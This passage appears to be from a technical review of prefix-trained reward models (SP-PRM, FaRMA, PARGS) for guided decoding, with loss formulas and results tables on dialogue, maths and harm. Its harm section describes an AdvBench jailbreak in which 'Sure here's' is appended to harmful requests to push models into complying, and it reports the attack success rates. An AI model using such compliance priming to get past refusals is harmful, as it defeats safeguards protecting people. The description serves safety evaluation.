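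For the sleeping-pill question, FaRMA's target is 2 for the pills opening and 1 for the bedtime opening. The pills opening would still rank higher if the base model recommended a double dose 99% of the time, even though later steps would then rarely reach the good ending.

Taking the maximum also makes the model's errors worse, a problem reinforcement learning researchers call overestimation bias. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and most of those tokens never follow a given prefix in the training data, so their scores are largely guesswork. If the errors in those scores were independent and normally distributed, the largest would be more than four times the typical size. The loss then passes the overestimate to the prefix and from there to earlier prefixes. This would be harmless if every candidate's score rose equally, but nothing ensures that.

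### Keeping the labels that another model agrees with

SP-PRM copies the preference label from each pair of full responses to their prefixes, then tries to remove the bad labels. Xie and colleagues cut each pair of responses at up to ten random points, which produced about 217,000 to 302,000 prefix pairs per task. A separate reference reward model then scores both prefixes in each pair, and SP-PRM keeps the pair for training only if the preferred response's prefix scores higher.

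The surviving pairs also get different weights. Let p = σ(g), where g is the reference model's score gap between the two prefixes. The weight is

w = 1/H, with H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of the reference model's judgment, so a more confident judgment gets more weight. A gap of 0.1 points gives a weight of 1.4, a gap of 3 gives 5.2 and a gap of 5 gives 25. The aim is to keep the trained model sensitive to the quality of the text so far while it learns about the ending from the copied labels.

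As a side effect of the filter, the reference model's scores determine which opening ranks higher. In the example, the reference model gives each of the two harmless opening sentences a fixed score. If it scores the pills opening one point higher, SP-PRM keeps the 80 pairs in which the pills response won and discards the 20 in which it lost, which were the only evidence that this opening can end badly. If it scores the bedtime opening higher, only those 20 pairs remain, and every label favours the bedtime opening.

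The same holds for the whole training set, because the reference model already ranks every surviving pair correctly. A copy of the reference model with larger score gaps would bring the loss close to zero. SP-PRM is therefore close to training a small reward model to imitate a larger one, with extra training on pairs where the ranking of the partial responses matched the ranking of the complete ones. In the dialogue experiments, the trained model had 2 billion parameters and the reference model had 7 billion.

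Xie and colleagues report that SP-PRM improved GPT-4 ratings by 3.6% to 10.3% across dialogue, summarisation and mathematics. The table gives the percentage of HH-RLHF prompts on which GPT-4 judged the guided response at least as good as the unguided one, with Llama-3-8B as the base model. Chunk-level beam search keeps eight prefixes and generates eight 30-token continuations of each.

| Decoding method | Ordinary reward model | Copied labels, no filter | SP-PRM |
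|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.7% | 47.7% | 55.3% |
| CARDS | 65.7% | 64.3% | 67.3% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 66.0% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Best-of-64 | 70.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |

The middle column shows results for the PARGS loss, which uses copied labels without the filter. Across six decoding methods and two base models, this version did worse than the ordinary reward model in 11 of 12 cases. An example in the paper shows that it can produce ungrammatical, repetitive text. Copied labels had improved results in the PARGS experiments, so their benefit seems to depend heavily on the models and training details.

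Best-of-64 (last row) never scores a prefix, yet it gained as much from SP-PRM as beam search did. So at least some of the improvement must come from better judgment of finished responses, which the reward model could have learned from the larger reference model. Beam search with 64 candidates per step generates about as many tokens as best-of-64, but best-of-64 outperformed it with all three reward models.

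Individual gains are uncertain. The percentages look like results from 300 comparisons, so chance could easily move any one percentage by three points. Many reward differences are also smaller than the reported spread. For example, with beam search on a 3-billion-parameter model, the average reward rose from 3.09 ± 0.31 to 3.19 ± 0.46. On summaries, every gain was between 0.01 and 0.07, with spreads of 0.16 or more. The direction of the gains is more convincing than their size, since SP-PRM improved the GPT-4 rating in 11 of the 12 dialogue comparisons.

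The methods rank in the same order on mathematics. On GSM8K, a 3-billion-parameter model without guidance solved 61.5% of the problems. ARGS lowered this to 55.0% with an ordinary reward model and to 61.0% with SP-PRM. Best-of-16, which generates 16 solutions and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, reached 70.5% with the ordinary model and 72.5% with SP-PRM. Training on prefixes recovered most of the accuracy lost to token-level guidance here, but best-of-16 was still more accurate with either reward model.

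### Results on harm

Average reward can hide a rare dangerous response, so whether prefix training reduces harm is more relevant to safety. Xie and colleagues tested this on AdvBench, adding "Sure here's" after each harmful request to encourage the model to comply. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary reward model | Llama-3.2-1B, SP-PRM | Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary reward model | Llama-3.2-3B, SP-PRM |
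|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 52.1% | 50.3% | 44.2% | 42.8% |
| Chunk-level beam search | 42.8% | 40.1% | 35.6% | 33.2% |
| Best-of-64 | 41.4% | 38.2% | 34.2% | 31.5% |

Without guidance, the attack succeeded 58.4% of the time on the smaller model and 48.6% on the larger one. Most of the improvement comes from guidance with the ordinary reward model. SP-PRM reduced the success rate by a further 1.4 to 3.2 percentage points across all methods, or 3 to 8% in relative terms. The 20% reduction stated in the paper's text doesn't match these figures. Best-of-64 again had the lowest rates.

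This test provides little evidence about harm that appears later in a response, because the added words push the model to comply from the start. It also measures attack success by whether the model produces a specified output, which doesn't show where the harm begins.

The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. Rashid's 2026 thesis still evaluates PARGS on GPT-2 Large, Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B. Nikulkov's prefix-trained reward models are newer, but their accuracy on dataset pairs doesn't establish that a steered response will end safely.
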